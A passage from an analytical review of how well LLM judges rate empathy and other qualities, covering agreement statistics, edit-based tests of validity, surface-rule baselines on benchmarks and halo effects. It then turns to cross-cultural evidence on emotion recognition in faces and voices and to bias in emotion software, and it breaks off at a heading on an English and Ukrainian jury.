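The same conversion matters more for rapport, the bond between therapist and client. The judge agreed with the students' average rating at 0.81, and the students agreed with each other at 0.72. But the 0.72 is for six students' ratings averaged together, and the equivalent figure for one student is only 0.30. A judge can therefore match the average much more closely than any single student does.

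GPT-4o-mini did worst on some of the emotions that matter most in therapy. Its ICCs for clients' fear, anxiety and depression were between 0.45 and 0.49, with confidence intervals that extended below zero. The researchers therefore tried five other models with the same instructions and rescored all the emotions with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It averaged 0.74 across nine emotions, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. They chose the best of six models using the same sample they tested it on, so 0.74 may be slightly too high.

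Newer models also did better on empathy. The average for EPITOME's three components ranged from 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini for their empathy scores. All four aspects it scored fell below 0.75, which they cite as the usual minimum for measures that inform clinical decisions. They note that their students were not clinicians.

### Judges on chatbots' replies

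Badawi and colleagues used clinical experts and many more ratings. Their first dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine from language models. For the second, MentalAlign-70k, the experts rated all ten replies to 1,000 of these messages on seven qualities from 1 to 5, giving 70,000 ratings. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each gave another 70,000 ratings of the same replies on the same qualities.

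Badawi and colleagues calculated two kinds of ICC. Consistency ignores a constant difference between the judge's ratings and the experts', so a judge that rates every response 0.8 points higher than the experts do still gets a perfect 1. Absolute agreement counts that difference as error. The table shows the range across the four judges.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
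|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

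On empathy, the judges ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the experts did but scored them far too high. GPT-4o's average score was 4.78, compared with the experts' 3.96. Subtracting the difference wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a judge whose average is so close to 5 has little room to score better replies higher.

The consistency figures are also less certain than they look. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages before calculating them, and left out replies written by a judge's own model. Each figure is therefore based on only nine averages, one per source of replies. For empathy, the confidence intervals extend as low as 0.33 and as high as 0.96.

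Averaging also means that these figures describe how well a judge ranks chatbots, not how well it rates a single reply. Errors on single replies were much larger, with a mean squared error for empathy between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the judge. Even after correcting for each judge's general leniency, the typical error was almost 0.9 points on a scale whose top and bottom are four points apart. A developer could use such a judge to decide which of two chatbots is more empathic on average, but a supervisor would still need to read a particular reply to know whether it was cold.

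Badawi and colleagues find the judges least reliable on safety and relevance, and suggest that rating these takes expertise the models lack. A simpler reason may be that the chatbots' scores are so close together that small errors can change their order. The experts gave nearly every chatbot high marks for safety, with averages from 4.46 to 4.96, whereas their averages for guidance ran from 3.07 to 4.51. That explanation wouldn't make the judges safe to use, since o4-mini's safety ratings averaged 4.97 and a judge that gives almost everything full marks will miss the rare dangerous reply.

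*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested chatbots on simulated users with delusions, found the opposite pattern. Its automated judge agreed well with human annotators on safety (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.82) but only weakly on four aspects of empathy (0.31 to 0.55). Its safety questions were about specific events, such as whether a reply confirmed a delusion, helped the user do something harmful or steered the user towards help, whereas Badawi and colleagues asked for a general safety rating from 1 to 5. As with empathy, judges seem to do better when a question is about something that happened in the text.

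Results elsewhere vary just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined 13 studies that correlated LLM judges' scores with experts'. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low ones were mostly for open-ended counselling and clinical texts that judges had to rate on several qualities at once. High agreement with experts on one rubric is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another.

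### The people who received the replies

There is now good evidence that an LLM judge can replace a trained coder for some kinds of displayed empathy, such as asking about someone's feelings or offering comfort. A clinic or company would still need a few experts to rate a sample of its own conversations, and it should drop any question they can't agree on. For these tasks, an LLM judge is also a better choice than untrained raters. In Chi and colleagues' study, the majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts marked.

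However, untrained raters may agree more than experts do with the people who received the replies. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, people who had shared a problem reported how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for a reply made them feel. When Kumar and colleagues compared these reports with the other ratings, the median kappa was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts.

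This doesn't prove that crowdworkers understand recipients better, because both groups gave high ratings. Recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness. Weighted kappa is higher when two raters use the same part of the scale, even if they disagree about which replies are best. A correlation would not be affected by how generous each group was, so the experts might do better on it. But a kappa of 0.11 is too low for the experts' answers to "would this person feel understood?" to replace asking the person.

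Kumar and colleagues did not compare Gemini's ratings with the recipients'. Gemini may overlook the same things as the experts, since its prompt gave it their standard. Or its ratings may be closer to the recipients', because the models typically gave higher scores than the experts did. Chen and colleagues' study has a similar gap, because its judge rated rapport as an observer would. Those ratings of rapport in one session did not predict how much clients revealed in the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that clients' own ratings might have given a different result, because clients and observers often see the relationship differently.

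None of these comparisons tested whether a judge's empathy scores predict whether people get better, and Chen and colleagues say their measures need such evidence before anyone uses them to guide clinicians. A judge that scores displayed empathy also can't detect empathy that a supporter doesn't express. In a later experiment, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, found that people often feel empathy but fail to express it, so someone who scores low may care but need practice showing it.

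The comparison with recipients would be the easiest to add, because the Perceived Empathy dataset already includes recipients' reports and Kumar and colleagues have Gemini's ratings of 50 of its conversations.

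## Do LLM judges respond to empathy or to its surface signs?

People who understand a friend's loss usually also write tenderly and at some length. A judge that reacted only to tender words and length would therefore agree with experts about most replies and have a high kappa. To find out what a judge is reacting to, researchers have to vary the understanding a reply shows separately from its tenderness and length. The simplest way is to edit a reply so that only one of the two changes.

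### Two kinds of edit

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues built a test on this idea. A construct-preserving edit alters the text but leaves the correct verdict where it was. A construct-changing edit alters the correct verdict, even if it touches only two words. The test gives each judge two scores:

S (invariance) = the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

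R (construct sensitivity) = the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Most earlier research measured only some form of consistency. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that consistency can hide serious faults. Two judges already in commercial use gave nearly the same results when rerun (a correlation above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers because of their position in the pair. Answer length hardly affected the 21 judges, but that result comes from a single rubric for comparing answers. A judge could pass every test of this kind and still fail to detect a change in the quality it is supposed to rate.

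A judge with a high S can have a high or low R, because the two scores come from separate sets of edits. A judge that gives every text 4 out of 5 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Any combination in between is also possible, since a judge could keep its verdict on any share of the first set and change it on any share of the second.

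| | High R | Low R |
|---|---|---|
| High S | Valid | Consistent, but measuring something else |
| Low S | Possibly changing its verdict at random | Invalid |

Averaging the two scores would hide the problem, since a judge that always answers 4 and a judge that always changes its rating would both get 0.5.

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to run one several times or combine several of them. Chen and colleagues predict that this will raise S and leave R unchanged, though they have not yet run the experiment.

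### Seven judges and 342 edits

Chen and colleagues tried the test on overclaiming in science, where a small edit can clearly change the right answer. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" is a weaker claim than the same sentence about all basins. They say the test covers four domains but do not name them, and the sentences they edited are all scientific.

One language model wrote the edits, and a second, from a different company, checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then compared each edited sentence with its original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. People made this decision because a model might miss the same problems as the LLM judges. An earlier version required a model to confirm that each edit widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits of one valid kind, and each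 time its response noted the change but called it unimportant.

The three annotators agreed on 85% of comparisons. Of 478 edited sentences, 246 construct-changing and 96 construct-preserving ones were kept. Seven LLM judges, each from a different company, then graded the sentences. The researchers chose the cut-offs that turned grades into verdicts, and a cut-off that makes a judge steadier also makes it less sensitive. They therefore compared all seven judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

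On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the surface edits and 32% of the real ones. So they were responding to overclaiming, almost six times as often as to irrelevant changes, but they missed about two-thirds of it. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.56, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had an R of 0.09. Llama 4 Scout's S was 0.98, so a test of consistency alone would have ranked it among the best. (The judges also missed more edits that made a claim more confident than edits that made it broader, which matters for rating honesty.)

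All seven models were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. S is probably too favourable, because it covers only changes in formatting, word order and formality. The researchers had also planned to test padding and elaboration, but dropped them when the annotators could not agree on whether the longer sentences made the same claim.

None of these figures estimates how well a judge detects empathy, since a judge that misses a broader scientific claim might easily spot a cold reply, or the reverse. The same method can be used for empathy if people can agree on which edits change how empathetic a reply is.

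### The same test for empathy

Suppose Tom tells Maria that he picked up the phone on Sunday to talk to his father about the football, and only then remembered that he had died. Her reply and three edits of it might look like this:

| Version | Text | Should "understanding" change? | Should "warmth" change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "I'm so sorry. Picking up the phone to talk about the match and then remembering must bring it all back. Those Sunday calls sound really special." | | |
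| Shorter | "I'm so sorry. Picking up the phone about the match, then remembering, must bring it all back. Those calls sound really special." | No | No |
| Generic | "I'm so sorry. Losing someone you love so dearly and then having to carry on must be unbearably hard. Your father sounds really special." | Yes | No |
| Cooler | "You picked up the phone to talk about the match and then remembered. That brings the loss back. The Sunday calls were important." | No | Yes |

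The generic version is as tender as the original and about as long, but Maria could have sent it to anyone whose father had died. The cooler version shows an understanding of what happened on Sunday but sounds like a case note. Whether an edit is superficial depends on what is being rated, so a change of tone is superficial when the judge is rating understanding but not when it is rating warmth. Chen and colleagues make the same point about formality, which is irrelevant to whether a claim is overstated but matters a great deal to a rating of tone.

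Suppose, with invented numbers, that we write a shorter version and a generic version of each of 200 replies, and a judge rates them all for understanding from 1 to 5. It gives 184 of the shorter versions the same score as the original, so S is 0.92. It gives 60 of the generic versions a different score from the original, so R is 0.30. The other 140 generic versions get the same score as the originals, even though they leave out specific details such as Tom's Sunday.

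Even 0.30 may overstate how well the judge responds to empathy. The judge changed its score on 8% of the shorter versions, where nothing important had changed, and the same rate of change would account for about 16 of the 60 changes. R also counts changes in either direction, but an empathy test should count only drops. If 15 of the 60 generic versions received a higher score for understanding, the judge got only 45 of 200 right, or 22.5%.

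A second judge with an R of 0.65 and an S of 0.60 might look twice as good on R alone, but it would also have changed its score on 40% of the shorter versions. A trainee who used it would wrongly learn that cutting a few words makes a reply less understanding.

The hardest part would be deciding on the right answers. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 69% of the padded sentences and 40% of the elaborated ones, and people probably disagree more about length in a condolence message than in a scientific claim. Tom might take a longer message as a sign that Maria cares, in which case shortening it changes its warmth. He might also prefer the generic version because he would rather not think about the phone. Only people in Tom's position can say which version makes them feel understood, although experts can settle whether a reply mentions what happened on Sunday.

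### Labels that a surface rule can reproduce

Researchers rarely run tests like this. They usually compare a judge's ratings with a public collection of labels and report how often the two agree. Chen and colleagues tested how well a program could match the labels in five such collections without using the meaning of the text. One version used only the length of an answer, another counted features such as punctuation, digits, capitals and hedging words, and a third used fragments of three to five characters.

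Four of the collections contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. (The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no comparable figure.)

| Collection | Labels that surface rules reproduced |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

A judge that agrees with 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench therefore does no better than a program that cannot follow an argument. A judge that agrees with 80% has probably picked up something more, but part of its score could still come from length and punctuation. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between how often people agree with the labels and how often the surface rules do. If people reach 80% and the rules reach 78%, we can learn almost nothing from a judge's score of 79% about whether it understands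 the answers.

Trying to remove one shortcut can create another. RewardBench tried to prevent longer answers from winning, and as a result, picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. Shortcuts came closest to chance accuracy on RM-Bench, which has answers in three styles and pairs each style with every other, so style alone is a poor guide to which answer is labeled better.

The MT-Bench result may arise because people vote for answers based on how they look, or because good answers really differ from bad ones in length and layout. Chen and colleagues can't tell which. "Surface" is also a slightly unfair description of the third set of rules, because a five-character fragment can hold the whole word "sorry".

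This check would be easy to run on empathy ratings. Gemini agreed well with Kumar and colleagues' experts on explorations, but a rule that looks for question marks might do almost as well. That would not be a serious problem, because exploring mostly means asking questions. It would be much more worrying if reply length and the word "sorry" could reproduce the experts' ratings of understanding.

Developers who generate their own examples have particular reason to be careful. Chen and colleagues ran the same rules on a dataset whose labels recorded only which role each generated text had played in its pair, and the rules were right 99.6% of the time. If a company asks a language model for 1,000 empathic replies and 1,000 cold ones, and labels them accordingly, its judge may separate them perfectly because the empathic ones are longer.

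### Warmth and understanding, judge and recipient

A judge with separate scores for warmth and understanding may be reporting one impression twice. Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods can expose this. Suppose the judge scores several hundred replies on both traits, and the people who received the replies do the same. The correlations, again invented, are:

| | Judge: warmth | Judge: understanding | Recipient: warmth |
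|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: understanding | 0.85 | | |
| Recipient: warmth | 0.45 | 0.42 | |
| Recipient: understanding | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The judge's warmth score looks reasonable, since it correlates 0.45 with recipients' ratings of warmth. Its understanding score does not, because it correlates more with recipients' ratings of warmth (0.42) than with their ratings of understanding (0.20). The judge's two scores also correlate 0.85 with each other, compared with 0.45 for recipients' ratings, so the 0.85 is unlikely to come only from warm people being more understanding. Perceived warmth seems to determine both of the judge's scores, which is a halo effect.

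The judge's understanding score predicts recipients' ratings of understanding slightly worse than its warmth score does (0.20 compared with 0.22). Unreliable recipient ratings could lower every correlation in the bottom row, but they wouldn't explain why the understanding score does no better than the warmth score, because noise in those ratings would affect both correlations equally.

There is good evidence that LLM judges merge criteria in other kinds of rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) warns that judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests to chatbots. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and were told not to mix the criteria. The rank correlations between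 most pairs of criteria were still above 0.93. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper by members of the same group, found a similar pattern in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style each correlated about 0.8 with a single underlying factor, though correctness was also partly distinct.

In Feuer and colleagues' study, asking the judges about one criterion at a time did not solve the problem. It changed the scores a lot but left the chatbots' ranking much the same. Conciseness remained separate from the other criteria, partly because it did not affect the judges' overall verdicts.

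Those overall verdicts also didn't closely follow the rubric. If a judge follows its rubric, its scores on the five criteria should largely determine which answer it prefers. But the scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. A simple halo effect would not produce the second figure, because an impression strong enough to determine all five scores should determine the verdict too. An overall empathy score calculated from the separate scores would therefore reflect the rubric better than one the judge gives directly.

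The four judges are old by now, and correlated scores are not always a mistake, since a correct answer is often also complete. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied 12 judges marking school essays. The raw correlations between traits were high for the judges (0.48 to 0.79), but they were about as high for some of the human markers (0.54 to 0.74), mainly because good writers tend to be good at several things. The study therefore estimated the halo, which is the correlation left after allowing for real ability. On one set of essays, the halo was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human markers. On another, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. On both sets, no judge had a stronger halo than the worse of the two humans.

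The halo effect gives us reason to distrust separate scores, but it does little to justify preferring human raters, because the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study hardly distinguished "seen" from "accepted".

There is less evidence on empathy, and it is more mixed. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored chatbots' emotional support from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. One general factor accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, and some pairs of qualities correlated as highly as 0.90. But the score for holding back from giving advice could change independently. It fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average of all nine scores fell by only 0.32, partly because two other scores rose.

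Huang and colleagues then made something close to a construct-changing edit by telling GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if the user asked for it. The score for holding back rose, as it should have, by 3.46 points with Claude as the judge and by 1.67 and 1.50 with two judges from other companies. This was a large change in an easily visible behaviour, so it doesn't show that the judges would catch Maria's generic reply.

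### Four raters without a rubric

The same researchers tested whether their empathy scores reflected the stylistic tastes of one judge. They asked four other language models to rate the overall quality of the empathy in 50 conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, giving them only a short request with no rubric or list of qualities. The four models' average rating had a correlation of 0.748 with the average rubric score.

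| Rater | Correlation with the rubric score | Usable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.726 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.673 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.640 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.474 | 50 |

Huang and colleagues argue that models from different companies would not have picked out the same conversations if the rubric had captured only Claude's preferences. This is a fair argument that the result does not come from a quirk of one model. The result is also stronger because not all four models used the rubric, so they could not have agreed just by following the same instructions.

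The figure slightly overstates how well the individual raters did, because it uses their average. The four individual correlations average only 0.63, and the highest is for a model from the same company as the judge. The conversations also came from models of very different quality. Some small Qwen models leaked a stray "Thinking Process:" heading into 28% to 72% of their conversations. If any of those were in the sample, the raters could have agreed that they were bad without considering empathy.

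A more serious objection is that all five models may share a bias. They learned from much of the same internet text, and companies train chatbots on people's preferences between replies. If that training led all five to rate long, validating messages as empathic, their ratings would agree with or without a rubric, and all five might give Maria's generic reply full marks.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of this objection, that the agreement comes from something peculiar to the training of recent models. If so, it should drop suddenly for older ones. They had five older OpenAI models, released between April 2024 and April 2025, rescore 30 conversations with the rubric. Correlations with the main judge ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 and rose gradually with the models' ability. The researchers conclude that more capable models are better at detecting the same real quality. But the older models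 also learned from internet text and people's preferences, so the gradual rise could also occur because more capable models are better at learning a shared stereotype of empathy.

Ratings from the people who received support are a better test, and Huang and colleagues report them in an appendix. They come from ESConv, a collection of conversations in which one person helped another with an emotional problem. On 74 of these conversations, the main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other LLM judges using the same rubric. On the 65 with usable participant ratings, its scores correlated at only 0.17 with how empathic the person seeking help had found the supporter, and at 0.06 with how much that person's distress had eased. The main text's figure of 0.40 for agreement with humans is based on supporters' ratings of how relevant their own replies were.

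The correlation of 0.17 does not prove that the judges share a bias. Most participants gave 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation for a judge to predict, and with only 65 conversations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.40. Still, 0.17 is far below the judges' agreement with each other, which was 0.75 to 0.85, and a developer who saw only that agreement would have had no reason to suspect that the correlation with participants' ratings was so low.

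There is a way to test for shared bias directly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion because LLM judges may make the same mistakes, and includes a check that would work here too. Suppose the four raters correlate 0.75 with the rubric and 0.50 with recipients. If a single quality explains all the agreement between the three, the rubric must correlate with recipients at no less than

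0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375.

A much lower figure would mean that the rubric and the raters share something that recipients don't recognise. This check would require all three sets of ratings for the same conversations.

Huang and colleagues plan to have at least three people annotate at least 30 conversations. These annotators will be observers, so the researchers would still need ratings from the people in the conversations, preferably after showing some of them a generic reply instead of a specific one.

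## Do ratings carry over between cultures and languages?

Suppose a charity runs the same LLM judge on its English and Ukrainian helplines. The English replies average 3.6 out of 5 for empathy and the Ukrainian ones 3.1. The charity may decide that its Ukrainian volunteers need more training, but that follows only if a reply of the same quality would get the same score in either language. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance between groups. A simple model shows what it requires:

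score = a + b × quality + error

Here, a sets the general level of the scores, and b is the number of points each step in quality adds. If a is 0.5 lower for Ukrainian, the judge can rank the Ukrainian replies perfectly, in agreement with Ukrainian experts, and still make the helpline look worse than it is. If b is lower, the judge will understate the difference between good and bad Ukrainian replies. Comparing averages is safe only if a and b are the same in both languages, and a high correlation with experts in each language doesn't show that they are.

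Groups can also differ in what they feel and how they show it, before anyone assigns a score. For example, face software might score a film as making audiences in Ohio happier than audiences in Osaka. That result is correct if the Osaka audiences enjoyed the film less. It is wrong if they enjoyed it just as much but smiled less because of display rules, the social norms about who may show which emotions to whom, or if they smiled in a way that the people who labelled the software's training pictures did not perceive as happy.

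Researchers can separate feeling from display by asking people what they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compares 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan, with the feelings those viewers reported. The reported feelings were similar across cultures, and so were many of the facial movements. But in Japan, many movements that accompanied similar feelings differed in intensity. Such differences can cause errors in software with a fixed cut-off. If a program counts a smile as happiness only above 50 out of 100, and equally amused viewers average 60 in one country and 40 in another, it will label most of the first group happy and most of the second group not happy.

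### Reading faces from another culture

*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) pooled 97 studies of how well people recognise emotions within and between cultures. People did better than chance everywhere, which supports the idea that expressions are partly shared across cultures. They were also more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group, by 9% on average. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, measured partly by telephone traffic. Members of majority groups were less accurate at judging the emotions of minority members than minority members were at judging theirs.

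Most research of this kind uses posed expressions, as Ekman's photograph-matching experiment did. It therefore shows what people think an angry face looks like, but not whether people make that face when they are angry.

Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, objected that only 21 of the 97 studies could test for an in-group advantage. In 66 of the 97, several groups had judged a single set of faces. If Americans judge American faces more accurately than Japanese viewers do, they may just be better at the task, and only a study that also includes Japanese faces can rule that out. Matsumoto preferred a set of 56 photographs in which Japanese and white posers moved the same muscles with the same intensity. With these photographs, American viewers did better than Japanese viewers on most emotions, whether the face was Japanese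 or white.

Supporters of the in-group advantage think people read emotions best in their own cultural group because cultures have slightly different "dialects" of expression. They think photographs in which everyone makes the same expression remove the differences they want to study. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes a test in which people from Canada and Gabon posed emotions as they would show them to a friend. Their expressions mostly resembled the standard prototypes but differed consistently between the countries. Viewers did better with their own group, especially on emotions for which the muscle movements differed more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the expressions identical.

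Both sides can therefore be right about their own data. The advantage seems to come from differences in display, which standardised photographs hide. Software developers should worry about this, because a program that does well on standardised faces from ten countries may never have been exposed to the dialects it will encounter in use.

But the advantage may be smaller than 9%. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) showed silent video clips of Dutch and Chinese people to 1,500 viewers in the Netherlands and China, who chose among eight emotions. On posed clips, Dutch viewers beat Chinese viewers by about 5 percentage points when the faces were Dutch, but also by 2 points when the faces were Chinese. A study with only Dutch faces would have found an in-group advantage of 5 points. After removing the effect of general skill at the task,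 the advantage is half the difference between the two gaps, or less than 2 points. The test used relatively clear expressions, because the researchers had dropped clips that people from the same culture couldn't recognise at better than chance.

### Fieldwork far from cinemas

People in Amsterdam and Beijing have watched many of the same films, so they might agree about what facial expressions mean because they learned from the same actors. Researchers have therefore looked for people with little exposure to foreign media. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes an early study in which Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the group reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans.

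Later fieldwork found less agreement. In 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, matched the wide-eyed gasping face to anger and threat. Westerners take that face for fear, and Spanish adolescents chose a scowl as the threatening face. The researchers spoke the local language and had long experience there. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* recommends such preparation because people explain more to someone who shares their daily life and obligations.

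The answers also depend on whether people may use their own words. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* analyses how Hadza people in Tanzania described faces. Six participants mentioned seeing or looking when they described the gasping face, and four did so for the wide-eyed face that is supposed to show surprise. Those numbers are no higher than chance, so they are not evidence of a shared Hadza interpretation. But some people seem to have been describing what the eyes were doing rather than guessing at a feeling. Someone who had to choose from "fear", "anger" and "sadness" could not have given that answer, so a classifier trained on those choices would not learn to give it either.

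### Six million videos

A much larger project studied when people make certain facial expressions, rather than how viewers label them. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a *Nature* study of six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled people's expressions, such as "awe" or "triumph", and another labelled the setting, such as a wedding. The researchers calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions was associated with each setting in each of 12 world regions, and found that the regions shared 70% of these associations. For instance, "awe" was more common in videos of fireworks, and "triumph" in videos of sporting events.

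The 70% figure is the share of associations that the regions have in common, not the share of faces that could be read correctly. Suppose "triumph" appears in 2% of sports videos and 1% of other videos in every region. The regions would match perfectly on this association, even though 98% of sports videos would contain no triumph.

According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the labels came from English-speaking raters in India, who made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each lasting one to three seconds. Google gave them no training or definitions because it wanted to know how an average person would see the expressions. Barrett objected that a network trained this way may encode the raters' beliefs, especially since they had to choose emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl".

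Those beliefs could not easily have produced all of the agreement between regions. A rater who noticed fireworks in a clip might have called an open mouth "awe" for that reason. But the network trained on the ratings analysed only faces, so it could not have connected "awe" with fireworks around the world unless faces at firework displays had something in common. Because the network labelling the settings might have been using people's expressions, the researchers repeated the analysis on three million other videos, with settings inferred only from titles and descriptions. The associations were similar but slightly weaker.

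The finding that a particular expression goes with fireworks in many countries would hold whatever the expression was called, but the claim that it is "awe" depends on the raters in India. Using one group of raters could also make regions look too similar, because the network would merge two expressions that people elsewhere tell apart. Cowen told Scientific American that the team does not claim to infer what anyone feels, and that the same expression at a sporting event might accompany a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

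In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues, including Cowen, addressed the problem of relying on a single group of raters. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate each one for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. A network trained on such ratings can learn a different meaning for the same movement in each country. Its output is still judged against what people perceive in an expression, not what the person making it feels.

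### Race, sex and age

Invariance can also fail between groups within a country. Cowen and Prasad checked their network on an existing set of labelled faces and found that it matched the labels about equally well across demographic groups. But this check can't reveal bias in the labels themselves, such as a tendency among raters to see more anger in Black faces.

A better test compares people whose expressions are equally positive. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared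 as the players smiled more widely.

*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), by Eugenia Kim and colleagues, tested four commercial systems in 2019 and again in 2020. In both years, all four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults. It found little or no difference in accuracy between men and women.

These results are old, and companies may have improved or worsened their software since. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its face service, so Rhue's finding about that product is mainly of historical interest. Newer accuracy tests don't necessarily compare groups. The 2026 test of Kokoro Sensor, for example, used only healthy young Japanese adults, so it could not have detected a difference by race or age. A buyer would need a new audit of a product's current version to know whether it treats groups alike.

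### Voices

People can recognise emotion in foreign voices too. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, listeners chose the intended emotion about 60% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and they did well even in languages they didn't know. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020) pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners did better than chance across cultures but were more accurate within their own, and this advantage grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener. However, Bryant (2022) points out in *Vocal communication across cultures* that very few of these groups came from outside rich, industrialised societies.

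The best-known exception has led to a dispute about method. Sauter and colleagues told Himba herders in Namibia short stories, such as one about a person who meets a dangerous animal, and played two sounds after each. The Himba usually picked the sound that British speakers had made for the emotion in the story, and British listeners recognised Himba sounds. When Gendron and colleagues tried a similar task, Himba listeners succeeded only when one sound was pleasant and the other unpleasant. The researchers concluded that the specific emotions were not universal.

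Bryant thinks the second experiment can't support this conclusion. Gendron's group had not checked that listeners understood each story, as Sauter's group had. When Gendron's listeners labelled the sounds in their own words, 69% of their answers did not fit the task. The experimenters had also decided which answers were correct, although a Himba listener might reasonably think screaming at a dangerous animal is a bad idea.

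Gendron's group has a good reply that questions the method itself. They invented sounds for emotions that had no single word in any of their participants' languages, including "gigil", the urge to squeeze something cute. American, Chinese and Hadza participants still matched several of these sounds to their stories at better than chance. If the task can make invented categories look universal, it may do the same for fear and anger. Bryant answers that a high-pitched squeal naturally suits a story about a strong positive feeling, so participants may have recognised a real connection between the two.

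Bryant prefers tasks with answers that don't depend on the experimenter's opinion. In one such task, English speakers looked at a picture of an emotional face and imitated the emotion with their voices. Shuar listeners in the Amazon then chose which of two faces each speaker had been looking at, and did better than chance for anger, fear, happiness and sadness. The correct answers were factual, but they only identified which emotion each speaker was trying to display.

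There is less good evidence about whether voice *software* carries over. *Identifying the evidence of speech emotional dialects using artificial intelligence* reports a model trained on Canadian speakers that identified the emotion correctly 22% of the time for Canadians, 16% for Germans and 14% for Persian speakers. The order fits an in-group advantage. But the model was choosing between four emotions, and guessing would be right 25% of the time if all four were equally common, so the model had learned too little for its accuracy to fall much on other groups.

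### An LLM jury in English and Ukrainian

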